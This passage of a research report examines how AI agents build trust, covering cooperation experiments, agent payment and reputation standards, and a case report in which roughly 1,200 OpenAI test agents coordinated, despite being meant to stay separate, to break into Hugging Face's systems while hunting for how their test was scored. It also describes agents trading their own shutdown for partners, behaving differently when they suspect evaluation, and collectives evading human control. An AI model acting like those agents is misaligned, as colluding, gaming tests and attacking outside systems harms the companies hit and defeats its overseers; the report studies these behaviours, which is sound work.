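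Coded chip contracts raised the average combined score from 0.77 to 0.89. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without a contract. With contracts in ordinary language, both reached the goal only 46 percent of the time, less often than with no contract.

Wyse and colleagues found that the judge interpreted agreements accurately, so its errors are unlikely to explain the difference. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed help with two, so players had to make further deals during the game. Those with coded contracts proposed 3.0 such deals per game, compared with 1.4 for those with ordinary-language contracts. When players with ordinary-language contracts refused a deal, they said 94 percent of the time that their contract made it unnecessary. They seem to have wrongly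 assumed that a vague agreement had already settled everything.

On boards where only one player could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent and left the stronger player's about the same. A stronger player that noticed this would have little reason to sign. When players could trade points instead of signing contracts, only one side received anything on 39 percent of these boards.

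The experiment paired each model only with a copy of itself, so it can't show how a reliable model would fare against one that breaks its promises. Most models also played each board only once under each set of rules, though GPT-4.1 played each five times.

### Telling models that they are alike

Playing against a copy may itself affect cooperation, since some theories recommend cooperating with anyone likely to make the same choice. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether models act this way. Before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, they told each of nine models how similar it was to its partner, from 0 to 100 percent.

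Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. The payoffs were the same as in CoopEval. A player that treats the similarity score as the chance that its partner will make the same change of plan should cooperate above 50 percent, so these six models were somewhat more cautious. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level because it treated its partner's choice as independent of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but went back to defecting as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

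The models mostly explained their cooperation as a way to get more points for themselves, and hardly ever mentioned the welfare of both players. Their reasoning was therefore close to what evidential decision theory recommends. The models were much less careful about where the similarity score came from.

In a further test, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models which set of questions the score was based on. Some scores were based on dice rolls or coin tosses instead, which don't predict how a partner will behave. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored the random scores, but when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

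A dishonest seller could exploit this by claiming to be 95 percent similar to the museum's agent. Measuring similarity instead of relying on the seller's claim would help, but the result depends on what is compared. When the researchers compared models' answers to moral questions and gave them the resulting scores, the models achieved about 72 percent of the gains from full cooperation. When they used very difficult exam questions, the answers differed so much that the models nearly always defected. Models that judged the similarity themselves, from their partner's answers and reasoning on the same exam, rated it much higher and cooperated far more.

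Kundu and colleagues rank the best similarity scores based on a fixed formula just above mediation. This ranking favors similarity because it compares results from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mediation had scored 0.83 and repetition 0.77.

### Concern for others or expected benefit

A model that helps its partner may value the partner's success, or it may expect to gain something in return. The difference matters when designing institutions, because a model that cooperates only for a reward will stop cooperating when the reward ends. Perrault and Wilder designed an experiment to distinguish these motives using only the models' choices.

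Each model played an agent that earned credits by completing tasks and paid 10 credits a round for its own computing. If its balance fell below zero, it was shut down permanently. The model chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another agent. Choosing some packages would cause one of the two agents to be shut down.

The researchers changed one feature at a time. In some versions, they told the model that future partners would see its choices, which raises the expected benefit of helping but should not affect how much weight the model gives to its present partner's interests. In others, they changed only the description of the partner. A "continuation" and a "fork" both started as exact copies of the agent, so helping either should bring the same practical benefit. If a model treats them differently, expected benefit alone cannot explain its choices.

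OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of both motives. It valued credits for a continuation, a fork or an agent with similar goals as highly as its own, and valued credits for other partners less. It often accepted shutdown so that a continuation could receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. When its choices were public, it became more generous with credits and with the tasks it preferred, but no more willing to be shut down. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, behaved similarly overall.

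Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own. The main exception was a partner that spent its spare credits on video games. Claude Fable 5.1 also let itself be shut down to keep a partner running. Making its choices public had little effect on them, perhaps partly because it was already so cooperative. A public record would therefore give GPT-5.6 Sol a reason to behave better but would do little to change Claude Fable 5.1's behavior.

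An agent that works for someone else can be too generous. Wyse and colleagues point out that people who share their bank details with an agent don't want it to give their money to charity without asking. An owner could similarly object if an agent valued a seller's money as highly as the owner's.

Claude Fable 5.1 also changed its behaviour when Perrault and Wilder told it that they would run the test many times and judge it by its average credits. It began to favour copies of itself over other agents, which makes sense if copies are likely to make the same choices. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 took more for themselves, even from their copies.

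### Playing for invented points

A model gains nothing from points or credits after the game ends. It pursues them because it is instructed to, or because it was trained to do well on tests. These experiments can therefore show whether a model understands how a contract changes the best move, but they show much less about what it would do with real money and a goal of its own.

Many models can also tell that they are in an experiment. GLM 5.3 mentioned this possibility in 19 percent of the responses that Perrault and Wilder sampled from the basic version of their experiment. It probably suspected an experiment more often than that, because even when told outright that it was being evaluated, it mentioned this only 46 percent of the time. An agent may behave better when it expects researchers to read its answers.

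Perrault and Wilder found several cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed its behaviour while the available summaries of its reasoning hardly mentioned the reason, so the models' own explanations are not enough to establish why they act as they do. Perrault and Wilder expect future models to have more stable dispositions, which would make results from one setting a better guide to another. Their three models are the newest in these experiments. The models in CoopEval date from 2024 and 2025, so its scores for individual models are already of limited use.

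Comparisons between mechanisms are more robust than the scores, because Tewolde and colleagues tested the same models on the same games with each mechanism. But the games left out most of the difficulties that agents face in real markets. Every payment under a contract arrived, every mediator followed its published rule and every record was accurate. No player could spend all its money before a penalty was due, create fake customers to vouch for it or return under a new name. These conditions favoured contracts, which did best, but they also favoured reputation, which still did badly.

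## Identity, payment and reputation systems now in use

AI agents already spend real money, and companies and standards bodies are building systems to make this safer. No single system covers a whole purchase. A museum's agent ordering a translation today might use one system to prove that it represents the museum, another to pay, a third to look up the seller's ratings and a fourth to record the terms.

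Chan and colleagues sort these systems by function. Attribution systems link an action to a particular agent, its user or another responsible party. Interaction systems shape how agents deal with others, for example through a shared format for messages. Response systems help people detect and repair harm by reporting incidents or undoing what an agent did. An undo function can help an agent's owner even if nobody else has one, but an agent's ID is useless until other parties recognise it. Visa and Mastercard therefore start with an advantage, because banks and shops already belong to their networks.

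### Who sent the agent

Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, argues that a shop needs to know which agent placed an order, whom it acts for and whether that person really asked for the purchase. Chan and colleagues call linking an agent to a responsible party "identity binding". Someone checks a person's or company's legal identity and then ties it to the agent, much as a registry ties a car to its driver. An intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only if a dispute required it.

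Visa and Mastercard both introduced schemes for AI agents in October 2025. Visa's scheme helps shops distinguish verified agents from other automated traffic. Mastercard allows only registered agents to pay, and is working on a way to trace each purchase back to the customer's permission.

A card payment can be traced to a bank that has checked its customer's identity. Fisher and McCormack (2026) conclude in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* that the choice of payment method determines whether anyone is accountable. An agent that pays through a company such as Stripe benefits from that company's identity checks, while one that pays from an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet may leave no identifiable person to hold responsible.

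By July 2026 Visa had announced live purchases by agents in Europe, with more than 30 banks and merchants taking part. Mastercard said all its European card issuers could support them. These announcements don't show how many purchases agents make. Birch also reports Meta's figures for its agent Muse, which reached 10 million US downloads in 40 days. Meta said shopping was Muse's most common use and purchases averaged more than $200.

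Birch points out that registration with a card network does not give an agent legally recognised proof of its principal that it can use in other kinds of trade. GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of identification codes for companies, has proposed a verifiable code to fill this gap. The code would show which organisation sent an agent, what the agent may do and for how long (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*). It would be much less useful if the organisation were a shell company with no assets.

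Under Google's A2A protocol, a common format for messages between agents, each agent publishes an "agent card" that other agents use to find it and learn what it offers. The protocol leaves others to decide whether to trust the agent. In a standards forum thread on *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that an agent's signature in A2A does not include the underlying model, which means that the model can change without any change to the agent's card or name.

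### What the agent may do

If the museum gives its agent the director's password to file a tax return, the tax office sees only the director and can't tell what the agent was allowed to do. In Estonia, a human accountant instead logs in under her own identity, and the system records which powers the company has given her and when they end.

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister announced a plan to extend this arrangement to AI agents. The plan grants agents neither new rights nor legal personhood, as Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation*, although Bloomberg's headline said that bots would get legal rights. In his personal account of the design under discussion, a person would request a second identity code for software to use. The code would probably begin with 9, so that anyone could tell it from a human's code, and would be kept in a separate register linked to its owner. The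 owner would then attach specific permissions to it.

Estonia is planning what this report earlier called thin identity. One code could serve dozens of agents, and the owner could replace them without changing it. Owners would find it harder to escape a bad record by starting a new agent, because the record could stay with their code. However, the code alone would not show which agent or model had acted.

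Other countries have no shared system to build this on. According to Fisher and McCormack, every major cloud company had its own identity system for agents by April 2026, and no two shared a standard.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, discussed the problem at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. One working group maintains OAuth, a widely used method for giving a program limited access to an account. Another works on identities for running programs, and a separate session covered how to trace actions that agents delegate to one another. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants questioned whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. The distinction matters if the museum's agent starts a second agent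 to compare sellers, since a seller may need to know whether the second agent has permission to buy.

Flanagan also points out that a seller can often check an agent's permission without learning whose agent it is. A translation seller, for example, might need proof only that the agent may spend $200. She is concerned about privacy because an agent's instructions can reveal more than a person's browsing does. Someone might ask for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. If every service saw the same identifier, dishonest owners would find it hardest to escape a bad record, but companies could also combine such details into a profile of any owner, including honest ones.

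### Paying with x402

An agent can buy without a card by using x402, the payment standard from the American cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A purchase works as follows:

1. The museum's agent requests something from a website, such as an entry in a paid dictionary.
2. The site replies with the code 402, which means "Payment Required", and states its terms.
3. The agent signs a permission to transfer the money, usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.
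4. A company called a facilitator submits the permission to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
5. The site sends the entry.

The blockchain then contains public proof that the holder of a certain key agreed to pay. It doesn't show who holds the key, whether the buyer and seller are the same person, or whether the seller delivered anything.

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that x402 had handled about 130 million transactions by May 2026, far more than rival systems from Google, Visa and Stripe. But transaction counts are easy to inflate. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. The study traced where the money came from and where it went next.

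| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21% | 54% |
| Internal: buyer and seller belonged to the same linked group of wallets | 64% | 17% |
| Unattributed: the money reached someone outside any group they identified | 15% | 29% |

In November 2025 three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then stopped within two seconds of one another. Whoever controlled them paid nearly nothing to do this, because the facilitators covered the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $356,000. Some public rankings list services by number of transactions, which gives sellers a reason to fake them. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment in January 2026, activity fell sharply.

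Ling and colleagues put the value of genuine trade between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure, about $670 a day, counts only payments to services in Coinbase's catalogue from buyers with no detected link to the service. The upper figure includes all payments that they could not show to be fictitious, some of which may be a wallet company's internal bookkeeping for real customers. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted differently and found 11.6 million payments worth $639,049.

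Even the true figure would be hard to interpret, because buying from a catalogue of data services may involve little or no risk. The catalogue listed 25,163 items for sale on Base, but they shared only 811 payment addresses. Of those, 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Among the forty sellers that received the most payments, a typical pair had no buyers in common. This is a problem for methods like that of Ramji and colleagues, described earlier, which judge an unfamiliar seller through other buyers who have paid the same services.

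### Ratings in ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for finding and rating agents on a blockchain. Singh (2026) reports that people from Google, Coinbase, the Ethereum Foundation and the wallet company MetaMask wrote it. The standard has been running on Ethereum since January 2026 and has three parts.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The number is a transferable token, so its owner can sell an agent's identity along with its ratings. A transfer is visible on the blockchain and clears the payment address that the previous owner set.

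The reputation registry lets customers rate an agent with a score and up to two labels, such as "uptime". Adding a file with proof of payment is optional. Anyone except the agent's registered owner and operators can rate it, and an owner can get around this restriction by opening another wallet.

The validation registry is for independent checks, such as repeating the agent's work with a deposit at risk or supplying an attestation of the program that ran. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found no confirmed deployment of this registry on any of them.

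By that date the three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents. Only about 7 percent had a valid description file that listed at least one service. Of the agents with a usable description, 77 percent used one of the same fifty texts.

About 99 percent of the roughly 155,000 ratings included no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. On Base, only 6 percent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 normally uses. Scores were also hard to compare because different people used the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100 or revenue in dollars.

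The registry's built-in summary is a simple average, which is easy to manipulate. Suppose the translation seller has four ratings that average 80, and the museum's agent buys only from sellers with at least 90. Even if scores were capped at 100, four fake ratings of 100 would raise the seller's average to 90. At the typical fee on Base, posting all four would cost about one cent. The registry accepts almost any number, including negative ones, so a rival could bring the seller's average down from 80 to zero with a single rating of −320.

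*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* also looked for reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Some of these reviewers may be honest. Ling and colleagues point out that companies that manage agents' wallets routinely fund many wallets from one account, so shared funding does not prove common control. The missing evidence of payment is a more reliable reason to distrust the scores, because it doesn't depend on guessing who owns a wallet.

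Designers could fix part of this by using the median instead of the average and giving more weight to reviewers who prove they paid. Even with a reliable score, a buyer would not know how much it could safely spend. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent that turns such a score directly into a decision to pay has no limit on its possible loss.

### Escrow with an evaluator

ERC-8183 is a draft standard from February 2026 for work that takes time. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, set out a process that would suit the museum's order:

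1. The museum's agent creates a job, sets a deadline and names an evaluator, who will judge the work.
2. It agrees a price with the seller and pays the money into a smart contract.
3. The seller submits a reference to the finished translation, such as its digital fingerprint.
4. The evaluator accepts the work, which releases the money to the seller, or rejects it, which refunds the museum.
5. If the evaluator has not decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

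Once the seller has submitted the work, the museum can't take its money back on its own. This protects the seller if the evaluator is independent, but the standard lets the buyer act as evaluator. The museum's agent could then read a good translation, reject it and keep both the text and the $200. Doing nothing until the deadline would have the same result. A careful seller would insist on an outside evaluator or withhold the full text until it had been paid.

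An outside evaluator could take a bribe, and the basic *ERC-8183* standard provides no way to appeal the evaluator's decision. In a forum discussion of the standard, one contributor suggested requiring evaluators to put down deposits large enough to outweigh a bribe and assigning evaluators partly at random, so that a buyer can't choose a friend.

Crapis and colleagues recommend recording the result of each job in ERC-8004, which would tie each rating to a payment. A seller could still pose as its own customer and evaluator, approve its own work and get its money back, minus any fees. An independent evaluator would make this harder.

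### Settling a dispute

If the museum and the seller disagree about the terms of their agreement, they need a record of them. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that runs private dispute resolution, launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger. Fisher and McCormack, whose case for accountable payments appears above, head the two organisations.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how the museum's agent would download the seller's terms and calculate their digital fingerprint before paying. The payment record would include this fingerprint, and both sides would keep a copy of the terms. If the seller later produced a different version, its fingerprint wouldn't match the one in the payment record.

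The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires much less. A seller only has to publish a small file containing the address of its terms, and the fingerprint is optional. A seller could therefore comply and still change its terms the next day, leaving the museum without proof of the old ones unless its agent had kept a reliable copy.

The parties can also agree in advance on which law applies and who will settle disputes. Courts in more than 170 countries can enforce the association's arbitration awards, according to the Legal Context Protocol website, but an award against an unknown seller is of little use. The protocol's *Level 4* guidance says that settling disputes afterwards is uneconomic for frequent, low-value trades, and suggests checking delivery before or around the time of payment.

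The protocol launched with supporters including Google, IBM and the payment company Circle, but their support is little evidence of how much it is used. The protocol also does not settle whether the museum's agent had authority to accept the terms, a question that the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* explicitly does not address.

### A market for real goods

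In December 2025 Anthropic tested whether agents could trade people's belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a budget of $100. Their agents then bargained for a week on the company's messaging system without asking anyone for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already had. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

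The agents in the real market all used Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market, two of which gave about half the participants the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus obtained $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a scale where 4 was balanced.

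The trial is good evidence that agents can find trading partners and agree on prices, but weak evidence that they can trust each other, because their owners were colleagues. An employee who failed to bring the promised bicycle would have had to explain this to someone in the same office. The agents could rely on their owners' workplace for the identity, reputation and repeated contact that the museum lacks when it buys from an unknown seller.

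The results also suggest that, even with better enforcement, an agent can keep every promise and still leave its owner with a bad deal that the owner never notices.

### Contacts between agents on Moltbook

Agents might form lasting relationships with one another if they met often enough. Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened in late January 2026 and soon had more than two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) proposes signs that distinguish real social contact from mere posting, such as replies in both directions, repeated exchanges and sustained conversations.

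Early evidence suggests that two-way contact between agents was uncommon. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that agents formed clear communities, but two-way contact was much weaker than in human networks. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found little real dialogue. The same agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their communities and enforced them on others.

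Enforcing norms could help reputation work, but repeated dealing requires the same two agents to stay in contact. Moltbook is a poor test of whether trading agents would do so, because an agent there loses no money by ignoring an earlier conversation, and people write the instructions that shape its behavior.

Payment records are a little more encouraging. Ling and colleagues found that only 6 percent of buyers from independent catalogued services were active on just one day, compared with 73 percent of all x402 buyers. The median buyer from these services was active over a 16-day period. Some buyers evidently return to the market, though these figures don't show whether they return to the same seller.

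### The four supports at the end of 2026

The table shows how the evidence applies to sellers whose owner a buyer or court can identify and to sellers known only by a name or wallet.

| Support | Agent with a known principal | Agent without a known principal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | **Present.** The buyer can return to the same owner even if the agent changes. | **Partial.** The same wallet can return, but its holder can abandon it at any time. |
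| Reputation | **Partial.** A record can follow the owner, but systems rarely share records, and the model may have changed. | **Absent in practice.** Public scores exist, but they are very cheap to fake or abandon. |
| Enforceable contracts | **Present.** The law binds the owner, although a claim is seldom worth the expense for a small sum. | **Absent.** Escrow can refund the price, but there is nobody to sue for any further loss. |
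| Property that can be forfeited | **Present.** A court can reach the owner's assets, if there are any. | **Partial.** A smart contract can hold a deposit, but x402, ERC-8004 and the basic form of ERC-8183 don't require one from the seller. |

The entry for reputation without a known principal is the most open to change because it describes a system in its first months. Its designers could require reviewers to prove they paid or to post a deposit. Some buyers may also keep private records that work better than the public ones, but the museum's agent has not bought from this seller before, so it has no such record.

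For a $200 translation, the museum would do best to choose a seller with a known owner and pay by card, or to use escrow with an independent evaluator. Escrow would protect the $200 even if the seller were anonymous, but it would not cover the museum's losses if the seller misused the website password. The museum should therefore share that password only if it could find the seller's owner and the owner could afford to pay for those losses.

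## A case report: 1,200 agents that organised themselves at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks found one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Together they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows how far agents working for the same owner can organise without registers, deposits or ratings.

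The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of those 700 ran one internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest, as far as the researchers could tell, ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

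### A coordinator and its successor

The agents chose their own names, often based on the name or number of their task. The one that started the main exchange called itself PHASEONE10841. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. METR later traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that sent them, and found that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout.

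About ten hours after the exchange began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, so it could work longer. Part of its name is confidential, and the published account calls it PHASEONE[big]. It asked for PHASEONE10841's notes and promised to give credit. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

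PHASEONE[big] went on to divide work among hundreds of agents. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from around 20 percent on 9 July to around 5 percent on 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, so it also influenced agents it hadn't messaged. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that began with PHASEONE[big]. As far as the published account shows, it could not pay or dismiss anyone.

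### Rules for shared work

Agents could share findings with little effort, since they still had them afterwards. Shared files were harder to manage because one agent could overwrite another's changes, so the agents developed a few working rules. An "owner" was responsible for a file or a line of work, and agents used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal.

Only agent B was supposed to change one of the shared files. The file disappeared, and B did not respond. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to upload it because that would break the rule. D checked how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody vetoed it. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

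A veto could also stop an agent from acting at all. One agent asked the others whether it could email an outsider, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access to something).

At other times the rules failed. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another found that somebody had changed its shared files despite a HOLD. It blamed someone reckless or malicious and decided to reverse the change and issue a veto. METR describes no penalty for an agent that ignored a HOLD, whereas the farmers in Ostrom's studies could fine a neighbour who broke the rules.

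Agents also repeated each other's work. PHASEONE[big] complained of "too many duplicate efforts". At least three agents seem to have independently worked out the same technique before a fourth published a version with reusable code, which was the one that spread.

It is hard to tell how much this organisation helped. METR believes the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time. But during the period METR studied, they never found what they were looking for, which was a general way to pass the test.

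### What stood in for contracts and reputation

Each agent had its own task and its own score, so these were not copies that cared only about a combined result. But many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and a method that worked for one might work for the others. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents therefore seem to have organised in large part because they shared a problem.

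The agents could also check many of each other's claims. They published code with their results, and others ran it before relying on it. Hundreds of agents changed what they were working on after one agent reproduced another's discovery and published the reproduction. PHASEONE[big] asked two agents to audit its early findings. A seller's reputation matters much less when the buyer can test a claim this easily, but the museum's agent can't do that with a translation.

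Claims that nobody could test in advance caused more trouble. One agent wrongly predicted when the agents' working environments would next restart, and persuaded others to bring their plans forward. A record of how each agent's earlier predictions had turned out would have helped.

Shared training may have replaced some of what people write into contracts. Agents often understood very short messages that seemed to leave out essential context. METR suggests they already shared much of this context because they were running the same or similar models on the same or similar tasks. Traders who share customs can also leave much unsaid.

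Finally, some agents were willing to risk their own task for the group. Certain experiments could permanently end the run of the agent that tried them, so recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. One agent agreed to such a test and never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent argued that KAM1196A had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and added "please honor commit". KAM1196A reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go". It apparently went ahead, although the researchers did not confirm this. The promise may have influenced KAM1196A even without a penalty for breaking it, but the second agent also gave it a separate reason to go ahead, so we can't tell which persuaded it.

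METR found few explicit bargains. In one, an agent offered to look after another's file if the other did the same. The researchers did not notice agents free-riding, for example by steering others towards generally useful work while doing only what helped themselves. But one agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had used it, because a rush of other agents might get the method blocked.

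### Proving who sent a message

For more than four days, any agent could send a message under any name. On the morning of 13 July, one agent admitted it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted response. A different agent worried that somebody might be doing this on purpose, since "names can be posted by anyone".

An agent called CDA23 then published a public key, a number that anyone could use to check whether a message had been signed with CDA23's matching secret key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. METR believes that CDA23 mainly wanted agents to be able to prove who they were when they told others to hold, go ahead or stop.

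Some agents took the checks seriously, and one verified three signed messages before agreeing to a HOLD. Another acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

The keys gave each name some continuity, but they could not show who had used the name earlier or which model was behind it. An agent could also create a second key, so the scheme did not prevent identity resets or Sybil attacks.

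Hundreds of agents had worked together for days before the first key appeared, and many had stopped running by then. They evidently did not need proof of identity to cooperate, probably because few had any reason to lie. An agent with a reason to lie could easily have disrupted the arrangement.

### Why the agents helped one another

Agents often mentioned helping their "peers" or the "collective" in their reasoning, which suggests concern for the group. But an agent could help others because their progress would make its own task easier. Perrault and Wilder also raise the possibility that agents running the same model coordinate easily because each can predict what the others will do. This could explain how the agents worked together even if they didn't care about one another.

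METR had AI models sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, and 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning a favour. This suggests that shared goals motivated the agents more than concern for the group did, but the researchers did not check the sorting in detail, and models' explanations of their own behaviour can be unreliable.

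The agents that risked their own tasks seem to be the best evidence of concern for others, but that concern may have been slight, because many of them believed they had almost no chance of passing anyway. Suppose a volunteer has a 1 percent chance of passing and gives it up for an experiment that raises the chances of 500 other agents by one percentage point each. The volunteer loses 0.01 expected passes and the others gain 5 in total. An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse, but one that gave each other agent's success more than one five-hundredth of the weight it gave its own would volunteer.

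One agent, 49903, did put its own task first. It came up with an experiment that could benefit only the others, since the results would arrive after the agent running it had finished. Several agents tried it. Minutes before finishing its own run, 49903 decided that the risk to its task was too great and removed its version.

The agents may also have cooperated out of habit. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised ways to collaborate when the tool was switched off, and the training reinforced this. An agent with such a habit might help others without weighing anyone's interests. It might also treat another agent's request as an instruction, a possibility that METR mentions but did not investigate.

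Some crude evidence supports the habit explanation. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, placed publicly available models in a simplified copy of the situation. The models asked other agents for help far more often when their instructions included a line saying they had been trained to collaborate. But telling models they were trained to collaborate is a poor substitute for actually training them to do it.

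The explanations predict different behaviour when the agents' interests conflict. Perrault and Wilder point out that an agent that cares about its group should keep helping a copy even when this harms the agent itself, whereas one that helps because they share goals should stop. The published record contains no clear case of such a conflict, because one agent's success did not lower another's score. Outside researchers cannot create one with the same model because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access to it.

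### How far the evidence reaches

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had also run some of the agents under investigation. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

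One of the AI searches looked for team structures, but the researchers had no time to read much of what it found. The totals for agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of who directed whom. OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication, though METR states that its report discloses any omission important to its conclusions.

The investigation covered only a few days in July, but agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other messages during training since May. Their organisation may have been less spontaneous than it looks, because the internal model had already learned some of the behaviour.

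The incident also involved only one company's models. Later experiments suggest that the tendency to communicate is more widespread. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) tested 13 models from five companies. The researchers told the agents they could exchange messages but did not ask them to, and frontier models did so anyway. But all the agents in a run used the same model, so the experiment does not show whether different companies' models would work together as readily.

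Whether agents coordinate unprompted can also depend on small details in their instructions. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents with connected tasks shared a storage space, and nobody told them that other agents existed. One model coordinated in all 50 test settings when its instructions included a line about checking the workspace again before submitting, but in only 1 of 50 without that line.

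The incident did not test agents with opposed interests, which is the largest gap. Unlike a dishonest seller, an agent at OpenAI had little to gain by posting a false result. If only the ten best scorers could have passed, agents might have had good reason to hide their discoveries or mislead their rivals.

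## What institutions for agents would mean for human control

If agents with opposed interests can't rely on one another, a large group of them may be less dangerous than its size suggests. The argument runs as follows:

1. Organisations of people with limited abilities do things that no member could do alone, such as building airliners.
2. They manage this because people can rely on one another's promises, which courts, property and lasting records help to enforce.
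3. AI agents lack most of these supports.
4. Large collectives of agents will therefore stay weak, however capable each agent is, unless someone builds the missing institutions.

Anyone who accepts this has a reason not to build them.

Organisations can achieve more than their members could alone, but AI agents may need less enforceable trust than people do. Economists explain the limited size of human firms partly by shirking and the difficulty of sharing knowledge. Hadfield and Koh point out that neither problem seems inherent to AI agents, which may have no urge to shirk and can exchange information almost instantly.

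The claim that agents lack these supports mainly concerns agents without a reachable owner, and even those agents have at least three ways around the problem.

### Copies, fronts and software

Copies that share a goal don't need to enforce promises to each other. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that it makes sense to treat such copies as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. Real copies may not share a goal. In Perrault and Wilder's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol took more for itself at its copies' expense. But the agents at OpenAI worked together even though they were scored separately, and their break-in at Hugging Face is strong evidence that agents without institutions don't have to stay weak.

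An agent can also use a person or a company as a front. The agent's partners then have someone to sue, but the agent has to trust the front. As Salib and Goldstein note, an owner can legally take whatever an AI system earns and break any promise to share it. A front also gives investigators a person to find. These difficulties matter much less if the owner wants what the agents want, as a criminal who set them to work would.

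Smart contracts can replace courts where a program can check the result. A program can check much of the work in a computer attack, such as whether a stolen password opens an account. It can't judge a translation as easily, so enforcement by software may be more useful to a group of hacking agents than to a museum buying a translation.

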